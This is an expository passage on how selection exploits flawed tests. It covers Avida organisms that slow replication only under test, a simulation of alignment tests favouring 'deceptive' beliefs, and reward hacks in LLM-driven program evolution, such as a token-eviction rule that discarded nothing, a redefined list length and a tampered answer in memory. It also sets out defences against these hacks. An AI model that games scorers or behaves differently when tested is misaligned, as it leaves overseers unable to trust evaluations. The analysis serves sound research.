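The evolved circuits and the Doom player failed in new settings because selection had never acted on how they behaved there. In an experiment by Charles Ofria, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, selection acted on digital organisms in two settings at once and favoured opposite behaviour in each. The organisms evolved to copy themselves slowly during a test, which let them survive it, and fast outside the test, which let them leave more descendants.

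### A world of programs that copy themselves

Ofria used Avida, a software platform for experiments on evolution that Ofria and Wilke describe in *Avida*. Its world has a fixed number of cells, each holding at most one organism, a short program that runs on its own simulated processor. To reproduce, the program copies itself into fresh memory, one instruction at a time, and then splits off the copy. Occasionally it writes a random instruction instead of the right one. Every instruction is legal in any position, so a miscopied program still runs, though it may be unable to reproduce. When a newborn organism lands in an occupied cell, the previous occupant dies. Programs that copy themselves quickly therefore tend to fill the world with their descendants.

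An organism can copy itself faster by using fewer steps per copy. It can also gain processor time by reading numbers from its surroundings, performing a logic task on them and outputting the right answer. In *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024) doubled an organism's processor speed when it performed certain tasks. One of these, the logical operation AND, takes at least nine instructions in the right order. The gain in speed usually outweighs the extra steps. If an organism needs 400 steps to copy itself and a task adds 20 steps but doubles its speed, it copies itself about 1.9 times as fast.

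No one assigns these organisms a fitness score, so researchers can learn an organism's fitness only by observing what it does, as Kumawat and colleagues point out. Avida therefore includes a test environment, which runs a single organism outside the population until it produces a working copy or runs out of time. Avida treats an organism that runs out of time as dead, because no general method can determine whether a program would eventually have copied itself.

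### Ofria's test and its repairs

Ofria was studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates. At such rates, populations that replicate slowly but are robust to mutation tend to beat those that replicate quickly but are fragile, as on the broad plateaus of fitness in Harris's model. Researchers first demonstrated this effect, called "survival of the flattest", in Avida, according to *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration*. To study robustness separately, Ofria wanted to stop the organisms from evolving to replicate faster.

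Charles Ofria set Avida to pause whenever a mutation occurred and measure the mutant's copying speed in an isolated test environment. The system eliminated any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent and left the others in the population. Lehman and colleagues include his account in their collection.

Copying speeds stayed level at first but later rose. Ofria discovered that the test environment gave the organisms the same input numbers every time, and that they had evolved to recognise those numbers and stop copying themselves. The system eliminated only mutants that copied themselves faster than their parents, so organisms that stopped copying during the test passed. In the population, where the inputs were different, they kept copying themselves at the higher speed.

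Ofria then gave the test environment random inputs from the same distribution as in the population. This helped, but copying speeds still rose. Certain tasks sped up the organisms' copying, and the organisms now performed these tasks only some of the time. An organism that did a task half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test. In the real environment, half of these organisms would then survive and go on to copy themselves faster.

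The repair that finally worked was to track copying speeds along each line of descent and eliminate, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

Ofria told a shorter version of the story to the magazine Discover in 2005, 13 years before the collection appeared as a preprint. In that version the organisms stopped processing numbers during the test, which would have lost them their extra processor time but need not have stopped them from copying themselves. The behaviour described in either version would have passed the test. The main point of both is that the organisms responded to the test's inputs, so the later version does not seem much exaggerated. Neither version includes the organisms' code or the number of populations that evolved this way, so nobody can estimate from them how likely it was.

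### Passing the test and having the trait

Lehman and colleagues note that evolution lacks foresight and intentionality. The organisms' behavior required neither, though Ofria's description of them as playing dead makes them sound cunning. Suppose the parent's copying speed is 1 and three kinds of mutant appear.

| Mutant | Speed in the test | Speed in the population | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
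| No faster anywhere | 1 | 1 | It survives but gains no advantage |
| Faster everywhere | 2 | 2 | The system eliminates it |
| Faster except on the test's inputs | 0 | 2 | It survives and spreads |

Avida programs can compare numbers and take different paths depending on the result, so a chance mutation can make a program's behaviour depend on its inputs. The test removes mutants that replicate quickly during it. Mutants that replicate quickly only outside the test survive, and their descendants take over the population. An organism doesn't have to know that the test exists or want to survive it for this to happen.

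The test also created the advantage of slowing down only on particular inputs. Without it, an organism that was fast everywhere would have done at least as well, and probably slightly better, since it would not need instructions to tell the inputs apart. The test was meant to select for slow copying, but it selected only for slow copying under test, and competition in the population still favoured fast copying. In terms of the Price equation, the number of offspring covaried positively with copying speed in the population even while the test was running.

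More testing of the same kind would not have helped Ofria, because it would only have removed more of the mutants that replicated fast during the test. Those were the main competitors of the mutants that replicated fast only outside it. Thompson's problem with his tone discriminator was different. Nothing rewarded his circuit for failing on another chip, so testing on more chips would have pushed it towards working on all of them.

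Random inputs removed the clue that gave the test away, but an organism could still pass by chance if it didn't do the task while being tested. Repeating the test would have caught more organisms. One that does a task half of the time would pass ten independent trials about once in a thousand attempts, but one that does it only 5 per cent of the time would pass all ten in about 60 per cent of attempts. The second organism would gain less speed from the task, so repetition would limit the improvement without stopping it. The system tested an organism only when a mutation occurred, so a mutant that passed once could leave exact copies that were never tested.

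Ofria and Wilke acknowledge that Avida's test environment also does not properly reproduce limited resources or interactions with other organisms, although they say it works remarkably well in most circumstances. Organisms' behaviour could in principle come to depend on any difference between the test environment and the population. Ofria's final repair avoided this problem by comparing organisms with their own ancestors as they ran. He could do this because Avida records everything and a fast organism did no damage before the system removed it. People who test an AI system before release usually want to find dangerous behaviour before it happens in the real world, so they can't wait for it and then remove the system.

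### A simulation of models selected by alignment tests

Harmful traits can also pass a test because it measures them badly, even if nothing behaves differently under test. Eicher (2026) explores this in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, using simulated populations of AI models. Each simulated model is a set of "beliefs" rather than a language model, and each belief has two numbers. Its *test signal* is what it contributes to the model's score on an alignment test, and its *true value* is how good or bad its effects on the world are. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if its test signal is positive and its true value is negative, though nothing in the simulation tries to deceive anyone.

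An earlier draft, *Evolution of Alignment and Values*, lists the basic settings as 300 models, each with 50 beliefs from a pool of 3,000, run for 100 generations. Each test question activates a random tenth of the pool. A model's score on a question is the average signal of its beliefs that the question activates, and its overall score is the average over all questions. A model's chance of being copied is proportional to e^(β × overall score), where β sets the selection pressure. At β = 5, a lead of 0.1 in overall score makes a model about 1.65 times as likely to be copied. True value affects copying only through its correlation with the signal.

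That correlation, ρ, is 1 if the signal tracks true value perfectly and 0 if it carries no information about it. In the simplest version, both numbers follow normal distributions centred on zero. The expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start is then

share = 1/4 − arcsin(ρ) ÷ 2π

The formula can be explained geometrically. After a suitable change of coordinates, the beliefs form a round cloud in which every direction is equally likely. The deceptive beliefs fill a wedge of this cloud, so their share is the wedge's angle divided by a full circle. The wedge is a right angle at ρ = 0, which gives a share of one quarter, and it closes completely at ρ = 1. At ρ = 0.8, the share is 1/4 − arcsin(0.8)/(2π) ≈ 0.250 − 0.148 = 0.102. About 10 per cent of beliefs are therefore deceptive at the start, even though the test is quite good. Among beliefs with a positive signal, which make up half the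 pool, the share is about 20 per cent.

If each model starts with 50 beliefs drawn from such a pool, about five are deceptive on average, and fewer than one model in 200 has none. If children are exact copies of their parents, selection can only change how common each starting set is, and can't remove the deceptive beliefs from an otherwise good model.

Eicher ran each setting 50 times with different random seeds. When ρ was 0, deceptive beliefs rose from an expected 25 per cent to an average of 34.7 per cent, because selection favoured positive signals and, with no correlation, about half of the beliefs with positive signals were harmful. When ρ was 1, the final populations contained no deceptive beliefs. The average true value of the final populations rose from about −0.03 at ρ = 0 to 0.40 at ρ = 1, but their average test score was between 0.39 and 0.43 at every value of ρ.

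### Did 10 per cent grow to 32 per cent?

Eicher's most alarming figures come from a version in which the beliefs form three clusters. Benign beliefs average 0.7 in both value and signal, while neutral beliefs average 0.1 in value and 0.2 in signal. Deceptive beliefs average −0.7 in value but have the same average signal as benign ones, so the test cannot distinguish a typical deceptive belief from a typical benign one.

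When the deceptive cluster made up 10 per cent of the initial beliefs, deceptive beliefs averaged 31.8 per cent of the final population (standard deviation 6.3 percentage points across runs). When the cluster made up 50 per cent, they averaged 55.3 per cent (standard deviation 7.5 points). Eicher calls the increase from a low starting proportion "a troubling result".

However, the starting figure is the size of one cluster, while the final figure includes every belief with a positive signal and a negative value, whichever cluster it came from. The neutral cluster contains many such beliefs. *Evolution of Alignment and Values* gives neutral beliefs values with an average of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so about 42 per cent of these values are negative, and most neutral beliefs have a positive signal.

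Selection probably added far less deception than the jump from 10 to 32 per cent suggests. For a rough calculation, suppose that the other two clusters share the rest of the pool equally and that all three clusters have the same spread as the benign one. If the deceptive cluster makes up 10 per cent of the pool, about 27 per cent of beliefs already count as deceptive before any selection. If it makes up 50 per cent, about 55 per cent do, the same as the final result. The exact numbers depend on those two assumptions. The rise from 25 to 34.7 per cent in the simpler version is better evidence that selection increased deception, because both figures use the same definition.

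### Better evaluators, changing tests and mutation

Eicher then let beliefs mutate by occasionally swapping one of a child's beliefs for another from the pool, which gave selection new material in every generation. At β = 15, the strongest selection pressure in that series, mutation raised the average final score from 0.70 to 0.96. True value did not rise with the score. With mutation, it fell slightly as selection became stronger, from −0.058 at β = 1 to −0.083 at β = 15, though Eicher does not report a significance test for that change.

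The last set of simulations compared several changes with a baseline. In one, the evaluator improved over time, which Eicher modelled by gradually raising the correlation between signal and value. This alone cut the final share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points, but it also lowered the test score. In another, the test changed over time, with new questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs. This alone made the average true value significantly worse. Eicher suggests that changing the test may disrupt the population until it adapts.

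The combination of an improving evaluator, changing tests and mutation worked best. It cut the deceptive share by 8.7 percentage points and raised true value by 0.122, both highly significant, while the test score (fitness) stayed about the same as in the baseline. The paper's conclusion lists fitness among the significant improvements, but its results show no significant change. Eicher describes the effect as a synergy in which each part makes up for the limits of the others. That may be right, but Eicher did not test the parts in pairs, so an improving evaluator with mutation might have done as well without the changing tests.

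The benefit of a better evaluator is also partly built into the simulation, which raises ρ directly. A real developer would have to discover which test results are misleading, and that requires some independent knowledge of true value. The result supports investing in better evaluators but does not estimate how much they can feasibly be improved.

### From simulated beliefs to language models

Eicher connects the simulation to AI development by treating a model fine-tuned from an older one as its offspring, and reused training data as inheritance. Models that do well on benchmarks attract more users and funding, and so have more successors. This reasonably describes part of the industry. But in the simulation only the test score affects reproduction, while real customers and developers also see how a model behaves in use. If they abandon harmful models, true value also affects which models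 have successors, and Eicher deliberately leaves this effect out of the simulation.

Selection between whole models also explains much of why harmful beliefs persist in the simulation, since selecting a model keeps its harmful beliefs along with its useful ones. Developers do choose between whole models, but they also train each one by gradient descent, which can change one kind of behaviour without waiting for a better model to appear by chance. This training can have side effects, and Eicher cites the finding that fine-tuning a language model on malicious code can make it broadly misaligned. The simulation has no such side effects, because swapping one belief leaves the other 49 unchanged. It treats beliefs as separate items with fixed values, but a language model's weights don't divide up that way, and Eicher lists this simplification among the study's limitations.

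The assumed distributions matter at least as much. In the simplest version with ρ = 0.8, a belief with a signal of 1 has about a 9 per cent chance of being harmful, and one with a signal of 2 has less than half a per cent. A very high signal is therefore strong evidence of a good belief. In the version with clusters, benign and deceptive beliefs have the same average signal, so even a high signal does little to distinguish them. Whether stricter selection on the test should help depends on which version is closer to reality, and Eicher acknowledges that the starting distributions may not match real cases.

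The simulation may also be too optimistic because its models cannot evolve to act differently under test, the way Ofria's organisms did. In most versions, each belief's signal and value stay fixed. In the runs with an improving evaluator, the signal changes, but only because the evaluator makes it more accurate. Among Ofria's organisms, speed in the test was at first a good guide to speed in the population, but selection then favoured the organisms for which it was a bad guide. In Eicher's terms, the testing itself would have lowered ρ. Eicher proposes a version in which models actively maximise their test signal, but has not yet run it.

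## Language models evolving code against an automatic scorer

Unlike the models in Eicher's simulation, a candidate program can sometimes change how it is scored, because it runs alongside the scoring code. Searches in which a language model writes the edits have produced new mathematics and faster software, but also exploits much like the deletion of answer files in GenProg.

### The shared design

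Google DeepMind introduced FunSearch in 2023 and AlphaEvolve in 2025, and open-source systems such as OpenEvolve follow the same design. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one round of OpenEvolve. The system picks a parent program from its archive and prompts a language model with the parent's code and three to five other stored programs that scored well or look unusual. The model replies with an edit, and the system scores the new program and decides whether to store it.

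The archive is divided into several subpopulations called islands. Each island breeds from its own programs, and every few generations the system copies some of them to a neighbouring island. A program that takes over one island therefore does not immediately displace different approaches on the others. Within each island, OpenEvolve uses MAP-Elites, the method that built the six-legged robot's collection of gaits. It sorts programs by length and by how much their code differs from that of other programs, and keeps the best of each kind. *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlphaEvolve also combines islands with MAP-Elites.

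Simpler searches can work too. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a script that has no islands, keeps only the best program found so far and makes one model call per round. For $28, the script broke ten records on Packomania, a website that lists the best known ways to pack circles.

### What the method has found

FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a set of points in an n-dimensional grid, with every coordinate equal to 0, 1 or 2, that contains no line. Three points count as a line if, in every coordinate, their values are all equal or all different. Mathematicians want to know how large a cap set can be. In two dimensions, the points (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set, and no set of five points does.

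Dharna and colleagues explain that FunSearch evolved a short program that gives every point a priority, rather than evolving the sets directly. A fixed routine then built a set from these priorities, and the evaluator checked whether the set was valid. When the DeepMind team read the high-scoring programs, they noticed that some used a coordinate's index only through its remainder after division by 4, which implied a symmetry. They restricted the search to solutions with that symmetry and quickly found much larger ones. This led to the biggest improvement in 20 years to the lower bound for cap sets.

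*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), a survey, calls the method's reproducibility limited because only 4 of 140 runs found the cap set result. The low rate means the search takes many runs, but it does not weaken the result, since anyone can check a finished cap set. The rate matters more to a researcher whose search fails, because at that rate ten independent runs will all fail about 75 per cent of the time.

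AlphaEvolve has results in both industry and mathematics. According to the same survey, it produced a scheduling rule that Google uses in its computing clusters and sped up one component of Gemini's training by 23 per cent. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a progress report published a year after the system's release, describes the system's algorithms as running in critical parts of Google's infrastructure. One of them reduced surplus disk writing in Google's Spanner database by 20 per cent, according to daily.dev's summary of the report. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) announced in July 2026 that all Google Cloud customers could use AlphaEvolve.

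In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve to 11 mathematicians, who ran more than 2,300 experiments in three months and published several papers on their findings. *On the number of symmetric chain decompositions of the minuscule lattices* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to gather data supporting two conjectures, although earlier work had given better bounds for one of the quantities. The paper also notes that AlphaEvolve seemed sensitive to the choice of scoring function.

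Cheng and colleagues tried three open systems on ten problems in computer systems research, mostly for less than $30 each. One evolved program spread the work of a large AI model across processors as evenly as a leading lab's private software did, and ran 13 times faster. On another problem, the search found nothing better than the best human solution. On a third, it reproduced a published algorithm, probably because the language model had seen the paper in training. We can't tell from a list of successes whether evolution does better than asking the same model for many independent programs.

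### Exploits that fooled the scorer

Alex Novikov, who worked on FunSearch, told Dharna and colleagues that evolving code seems particularly prone to reward hacking, because the scorer has to run whatever the model writes. Some evolved programs altered their own inputs or variables they shared with other code. Others returned the wrong type of value, or an unusual value that the scoring code mishandled. One program found the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to something easier to match.

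Bäuerle and colleagues call reward hacking a frequent failure in AlphaEvolve experiments but, like Novikov, don't report how often it happened. One of their mathematicians found that the system had defined a new type of list and changed the meaning of its length. AlphaEvolve cannot modify the user's scoring function, but the scorer presumably got the length from the candidate's own code, so the system could cheat without modifying the scorer. Another participant said that when an experiment seemed to be going well, the system was often cheating.

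Some exploits involve no tampering. The load-balancing problem in Cheng and colleagues' study concerned models made of many sub-networks, called experts, that share a set of processors. One candidate scored high for balance by giving 97 per cent of the experts zero weight. The researchers then required at least one copy of every expert.

### A rule for discarding context that discarded nothing

When a language model reads a prompt, it stores numbers for each token (a word or part of a word) so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for every word it writes. With long prompts, this store can take up as much memory as the model itself. Poudel and colleagues evolved rules for choosing which tokens to discard after the model has read the prompt and before it answers. They scored the rules on RULER, a benchmark of 13 tasks, many of which require finding facts hidden in a long text. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct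 scored 95.7 with nothing discarded.

Each candidate program gave every token an importance score and returned the positions of the tokens to keep. Its last line moved the positions of the most important tokens to the end of the list, then cut off the rest. Suppose five tokens have importance 0.2, 0.9, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.4, and there is room for two. The reordered list might be 3, 1, 5, 4, 2, and the cut leaves positions 4 and 2. In two of four runs, the language model's edit removed the cut, so the program returned every position and the surrounding code kept every token.

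The scorer did not check the length of the list. Both runs scored 95.6 at a setting where the rule should have discarded 88 per cent of the tokens. A rule that did discard them could hardly compete, because it would lose some information needed for the tasks. Once a program keeps everything, its importance scores have no effect, so selection can no longer improve them.

Poudel and colleagues were suspicious because the score was so close to the one without compression. They counted the tokens and found none missing, so they restored the cut in both programs and made the scorer reject lists of the wrong length. One program then scored 68.2 and the other 27.0, while the five existing methods in the same comparison scored between 42.2 and 70.6. Both programs had scored 95.6 before the fix, even though one had a fairly competitive rule and the other had a rule worse than every existing method.

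The exploit reappeared in a longer run of 1,500 rounds, even though the researchers had by then marked the selection code as off limits and left only the importance formula open to editing. At round 1,073, the best program scored about 90.7 at a slightly milder setting, which required discarding 83 per cent of tokens. At round 1,264, it was displaced by a program that scored about 96 but no longer discarded the tokens. The markings did not prevent this because OpenEvolve's standard prompt did not mention them and the code that applied edits did not check them.

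### What the extra diversity settings changed

Poudel and colleagues designed the first four runs to test whether more variety would help evolution escape a poor starting point. The starting program combined five measures of a token's importance. In an earlier run with 3 islands and 200 programs, evolution had never moved beyond those five of the 17 available measures. The four runs each lasted 500 rounds and had 9 or 12 islands and 400 or 600 programs. Three of them also used a higher temperature, which makes the language model's edits more random.

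No program in those 2,000 rounds used any of the three measures that make up FRC, the study's best rule, which scored 84.6 with 88 per cent of tokens discarded. The two runs without the exploit ended at 28.9 and 20.6, well below the earlier run's 73.4. The researchers attribute the 20.6 to too high a temperature. Extra islands did not protect against the exploit either. All the islands used the same scorer, and migration can carry an exploit from one to the next.

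Changing the starting program helped more. When the researchers rewrote it so that the missing measures appeared by name as required inputs, a single run of 500 rounds produced a program that used one of them and scored 90.1 with 83 per cent of tokens discarded. Naming the measures in the code may have been enough to get the language model to use one.

These runs are weak evidence about islands in general. The researchers changed several settings at once and ran each combination only once. They also used the same mid-sized language model throughout, because the alternative wrote edits in the wrong format. They acknowledge that a stronger model might have found the better measures from the original starting point.

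Evolution contributed little to FRC. The researchers chose its three measures after a literature review, and their starting program already scored about 91.2 with 83 per cent of tokens discarded. Evolution adjusted the three weights and added about 0.2 points.

### How selection favours lucky candidates

A gain as small as 0.2 may be luck. Whenever scores contain random errors, selecting the highest score also selects for a favourable error.

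Suppose that 1,000 candidates all have a true score of 70, and that each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 points. About 1 in 1,000 errors is more than 3.09 standard deviations above zero, so on average one candidate has an error that large. The largest error averages slightly more, about 3.24 standard deviations or 6.5 points, because it is occasionally much larger. The top-scoring candidate therefore appears to score about 76.5, but would average 70 on fresh tests. With 10 candidates, the largest error averages about 1.5 standard deviations, and with 10,000, about 3.9.

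If the candidates differ in quality, some of the winner's lead is real. When true scores and errors are both normally distributed and vary equally, about half of the lead should remain on a new test. Evolved programs are also often close relatives with similar errors, so 1,000 of them usually provide fewer chances for a lucky score than 1,000 independent candidates would.

A lucky score can also block later progress if the archive keeps it. Suppose a stored program has a true score of 70 but a recorded score of 76.5, and it competes with a child whose true score is 73. The search would accept this real improvement only about 4 per cent of the time, because error would have to raise the child's score by more than 3.5 points, or 1.75 standard deviations.

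This problem arises with running times and simulations, but not with the size of a cap set, which has no random error. One of Cheng and colleagues' tasks used a network simulator with random start times. On that task, one open system's results differed by almost 15 points between identical runs, and another system rejected at least 89 per cent of the proposed programs. Cheng and colleagues recommend scoring each program several times and taking the median. Averaging has a similar effect that is easier to calculate. The mean of 16 independent measurements has a quarter of the error of a single one, which would reduce the winner's expected overestimate in the example from 6.5 points to 1.6.

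Repeating a test does not help when the error comes from the choice of test tasks. Poudel and colleagues' language model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so a rule gets the same score every time on the same tasks. But in the run that produced FRC, the scorer used only 2 per cent of RULER in its first stage and 5 per cent in its second, and a rule might happen to suit that sample. Google Cloud advises AlphaEvolve users to fix the random seeds. This makes scores repeatable, but a program that scored well by chance with those seeds will get the same score when the user runs it again.

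Poudel and colleagues measured the gain of 0.2 on the full benchmark, but another table in the paper lists 91.23 for the evolved weights, which would leave almost no gain. FRC also beat the existing methods on a second language model and on longer texts. These results support the choice of the three measures, which the starting program already contained, more than they support the final adjustment.

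### Which defences stop which exploits

Google Cloud and Cheng and colleagues recommend overlapping sets of defences. The table applies them to the cases above.

| Defence | What it would stop | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Testing winners on held-out data | Memorised answers and lucky winners | The rule that discarded nothing, which would also score well on new texts |
| Checking that protected code is unchanged | The removal of the cut at round 1,264 | The same removal in the earlier runs, where the model was allowed to edit that line |
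| Allowing only small edits in a permitted region | Changes to limits and data outside that region | The 97 per cent of experts with zero weight |
| Hiding the scoring code from the language model | Programs that the model writes to fit a flaw it has read about | Flaws that the search finds by trial and error |
| Banning certain system functions | Tampering that relies on those functions | Missing length checks and wrong types of output |
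| Running a program twice on the same input | Outputs that vary at random | Any exploit that works every time |
| Checking the output's type, length and range | The rule that discarded nothing | Flaws that nobody thought to check for |

Held-out data is a fair test only if the search doesn't use it to select programs. Poudel and colleagues describe their second scoring stage as held-out, but it made up 75 per cent of the fitness that decided which programs stayed in the archive. On LongBench-v2, a separate benchmark of long-document comprehension, FRC got 18.7 per cent of the four-choice questions right with 83 per cent of tokens discarded, which is worse than guessing, while an existing method got 26.4 per cent. Cheng and colleagues used 30 per cent of their recorded workloads to guide one search and then reported results on the full set, which seems to have included that 30 per cent. Google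 Cloud recommends validating winners after the experiment. This can stop a user from adopting a bad program, but only after the search has used rounds on it.

Cheng and colleagues found that exploits were more common and harder to spot when the language model could rewrite a whole file. In one case, a rewrite deleted the variable that held a processor's memory limit, and the program caught the resulting error and carried on. In another, a program meant to find cheap routes for data left out some of the data, which cut the apparent cost by 90 per cent. The researchers argue that allowing only small edits would have protected the memory limit. Poudel and colleagues' long run shows that this works only if the software rejects edits outside the permitted region, which the version of OpenEvolve they used did not do. They estimate that adding this check would take about ten lines of code. Comparing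 the protected code before and after each edit, as Google Cloud advises, would also work. Small edits also keep each new program similar to its parent, so Cheng and colleagues suggest allowing full rewrites later, when a search needs more variety.

Google Cloud suggests putting the scoring logic in a separate file that the language model cannot see. This makes it harder for the model to plan an exploit, but a program that keeps every token still scores well even if the model that wrote it has never seen the scoring logic. Hiding the file also does not necessarily keep the running program out of the scorer's memory, where one of FunSearch's programs found the correct answer. It would be safer to run the candidate in a separate process and pass only plain numbers back to the scorer, which should stop both the edited answer and the list with a redefined length.

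Some systems use a second AI model to look for exploits. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a single inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and spread through the population. In its system, Vesper, a separate agent reads the code of each candidate that passes evaluation, and Vesper bars suspected exploits from becoming parents. Such an agent might catch an exploit that no fixed check covers, but it might also overlook a missing cut of a few characters or reject an unusual program that works. Bäuerle and colleagues used an AI critic to look for known loopholes in an experiment before it started. The critic caught common ones, but exploits still appeared regularly once evolution began.

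Even a scorer that candidates cannot alter may give a perfect score to a bad result. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes evolving the software around a coding model and testing it on 30 tasks that required working code without security holes. Candidates could not rewrite the scorer or the tests, but one search still reported 100 per cent on every measure, compared with a combined score of 46.7 for the original software. The paper calls the perfect score an artifact and attributes it to the rule for accepting changes, since the protections around the scorer had held. It also describes changes that fitted the search tasks so closely that they could not work elsewhere. Testing on new tasks would expose those changes, which stronger protections around the scorer would not catch.

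## Searches for variety that lost it or faked it

Code searches such as AlphaEvolve use islands and archives because a population can lose most of its variety within a few dozen generations. Neither precaution is reliable, because programs on separate islands can become nearly identical and an archive can fill with candidates that differ mainly in their labels.

### How fast variety disappears

Strong selection removes variety quickly. Suppose a researcher starts with 1,024 different candidates and, in each generation, keeps the better half and makes two copies of each. The best candidate's share doubles every generation, so its copies fill the whole population after ten generations (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Milder selection takes longer. If the best type leaves twice as many offspring as each of the others, it makes up about half the population after ten generations and 99.9 per cent after twenty.

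Chance removes variety even without selection. Suppose that each of N children copies a randomly picked parent, with no mutation, and define variety as the probability that two members of the population differ. Two children share a parent with probability 1/N, and are then identical. Otherwise they copy two different parents, and differ as often as two parents did. The expected variety therefore shrinks by the same factor in every generation:

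variety after t generations = starting variety × (1 − 1/N)^t

With N = 50, about 36 per cent of the original variety is left after 50 generations. An island of 25 programs would keep only 13 per cent. Islands can still help, because different islands tend to lose different types, but only if few programs move between them.

Mutation has to replace the variety that selection and chance remove, and language models are often bad at this. In Gurkan and colleagues' experiment without selection, a typical chain of 300 language-model mutations visited about 10 program structures, compared with 143 for conventional random mutation. Chains prompted for "a small mutation" visited 1.7 structures on average, while chains prompted for "exploratory modifications" visited 140. Prompts with similar meanings sometimes gave very different results, so Gurkan and colleagues suggest testing a prompt without selection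 before using it in a real search.

### Islands that converged on the same program

*MadEvolve* (Li, Zang and Münchmeyer, 2026) describes a system that evolves programs for cosmology, and reports both a bad score and a loss of variety. One task was to reconstruct the distribution of matter in the early universe from its distribution today. Simulations supply both distributions, so the evaluator could compute how well a reconstruction correlated with the truth at each spatial scale.

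At first, the score was the average correlation over all scales, weighted equally. Evolution produced programs that did slightly better at small scales and much worse at large ones. Suppose two of ten scales are large and eight are small. A program that loses 0.3 at each large scale and gains 0.1 at each small one raises its average by (8 × 0.1 − 2 × 0.3) ÷ 10 = 0.02. The physicists wanted to measure traces of ancient sound waves, which show up mainly at large scales, so they called these programs "scientifically useless". They added a penalty for low correlation at large scales, and report that this effectively eliminated the problem.

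MadEvolve keeps five islands by default and copies some of each island's best programs to the next island every five generations. It also has a MAP-Elites grid and a separate archive of top scorers. In several early runs, all the islands still converged on nearly identical programs, and further evolution brought little improvement. Migration alone can cause this convergence. With five islands in a ring, a program that ranks among the best on each island it reaches can spread to all of them in four migrations.

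Li and colleagues responded by adjusting how often and how much the islands exchanged, how the system chose between language models, and how often it asked for small edits or full rewrites. They found that trial runs of 30 to 50 generations were enough to reveal the problem. They do not say how many runs collapsed or which adjustment helped most, so another team would have to find its own settings. Adding islands does not reliably fix the problem either, as the searches for rules to discard tokens showed.

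In the final runs, evolution raised the correlation on the reconstruction task from 0.752 to 0.924 when it started from a standard method, and from 0.933 to 0.959 when it started from the best human method that Li and colleagues knew of. On two other tasks, it raised a correlation from 0.743 to 0.971 and cut an error by 63 per cent. But after 1,165 generations, the run that started from the standard method had not matched the better human method or rediscovered it, although that method is well known. Even a search that maintains several approaches may stay fairly close to its starting program.

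### Prompts full of failed attempts

*PACEvolve* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied the same kind of stagnation in more than 200 experiments of 1,000 steps each. In one task, the system had to recover the equation of an oscillator from data. Searches that did not find a good formula early seldom found one later. In ten runs of OpenEvolve on this task, the best run's error was more than 1,000 times smaller than the worst run's.

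Yan and colleagues trace the stagnation to the prompt. Most attempts fail, so a prompt that includes the history of the search fills with failures, and the language model then tends to propose more ideas of the same kind. Yan and colleagues also criticise the usual way of connecting islands, in which copies of the best performers replace an island's worst on a fixed schedule, whether or not the island needs them.

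Their system, PACEvolve, removes weak ideas from the prompt but keeps a separate record of them so that the model does not try them again. It also measures whether a search is still getting anywhere:

relative progress = (old best error − new best error) ÷ (old best error − target error)

PACEvolve measures progress as a fraction of the remaining distance to the target, because improvements usually get smaller as a search approaches it. If the target is zero, a drop from 10 to 8 counts as 0.2, and so does a drop from 1 to 0.8. The system keeps a running average of this relative progress for each island. When the average falls below a threshold, it either returns the island to an earlier state and deletes the later history from the prompt, or brings in material from another island. It favours going back if the island is ahead of the others.

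Yan and colleagues report that PACEvolve beat existing systems on several benchmarks, so these changes seem worth making, but the explanation is less certain. Failed attempts in the prompt may make convergence worse, but they can't be its only cause, because most of Gurkan and colleagues' chains converged with prompts that contained only the current program and the rules of the programming language.

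### MAP-Elites, step by step

MAP-Elites, which produced the six-legged robot's collection of gaits, protects variety by limiting which candidates compete with each other. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) explains the method using robot design as an example.

1. The user chooses a score, such as speed, and a few features, such as height and weight.
2. The user divides each feature into ranges. Three ranges of height and three of weight make a grid of nine cells.
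3. The program generates some random robots, measures them, and puts each one in the cell that matches its height and weight. If two robots belong in the same cell, the faster one stays.
4. The program picks a filled cell at random, makes a mutated copy of its robot, and measures the copy.
5. If the copy's own cell is empty or holds a slower robot, the copy takes the cell. Otherwise the program discards it.

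The program repeats the last two steps until the budget runs out.

Suppose a tall, heavy robot that moves at 2 metres per second produces a short, light child that moves at 0.5. Ordinary selection would probably eliminate the child. MAP-Elites keeps it unless the archive already holds a short, light robot that is at least as fast. The child's descendants may later improve other cells, including its parent's. Mouret and Clune report that MAP-Elites often finds a better overall winner than searches for only the highest score, because it is less likely to get stuck at a local optimum.

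The method guarantees variety only in the features the user chose, so nine robots of different heights and weights might all hop on one leg. It also accepts any valid candidate into an empty cell, however bad. This rule does little harm when a program measures height and weight directly, but when a language model assigns candidates to cells, a wrong label can fill an empty cell and make the archive look more varied than it is.

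### Puzzles with false labels

This happened in ACES, a system built to produce varied and difficult Python puzzles (Pourcel, Colas and colleagues, 2023, *Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models*). Its archive has 21,700 cells, one for each combination of up to five programming skills, such as recursion or string manipulation, from a list of 20.

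In each round, ACES picks a target cell, defined by a combination of skills, at random and finds the three nearest cells that contain puzzles. It shows a language model one puzzle from each, preferring hard ones, and prompts it to write new puzzles that need the target skills. Another model then tries to solve each new puzzle 50 times. ACES discards any puzzle that this model never solves and measures the difficulty of the others by the percentage of failed attempts. Finally, a labelling model lists the skills that each puzzle requires, which determines its cell.

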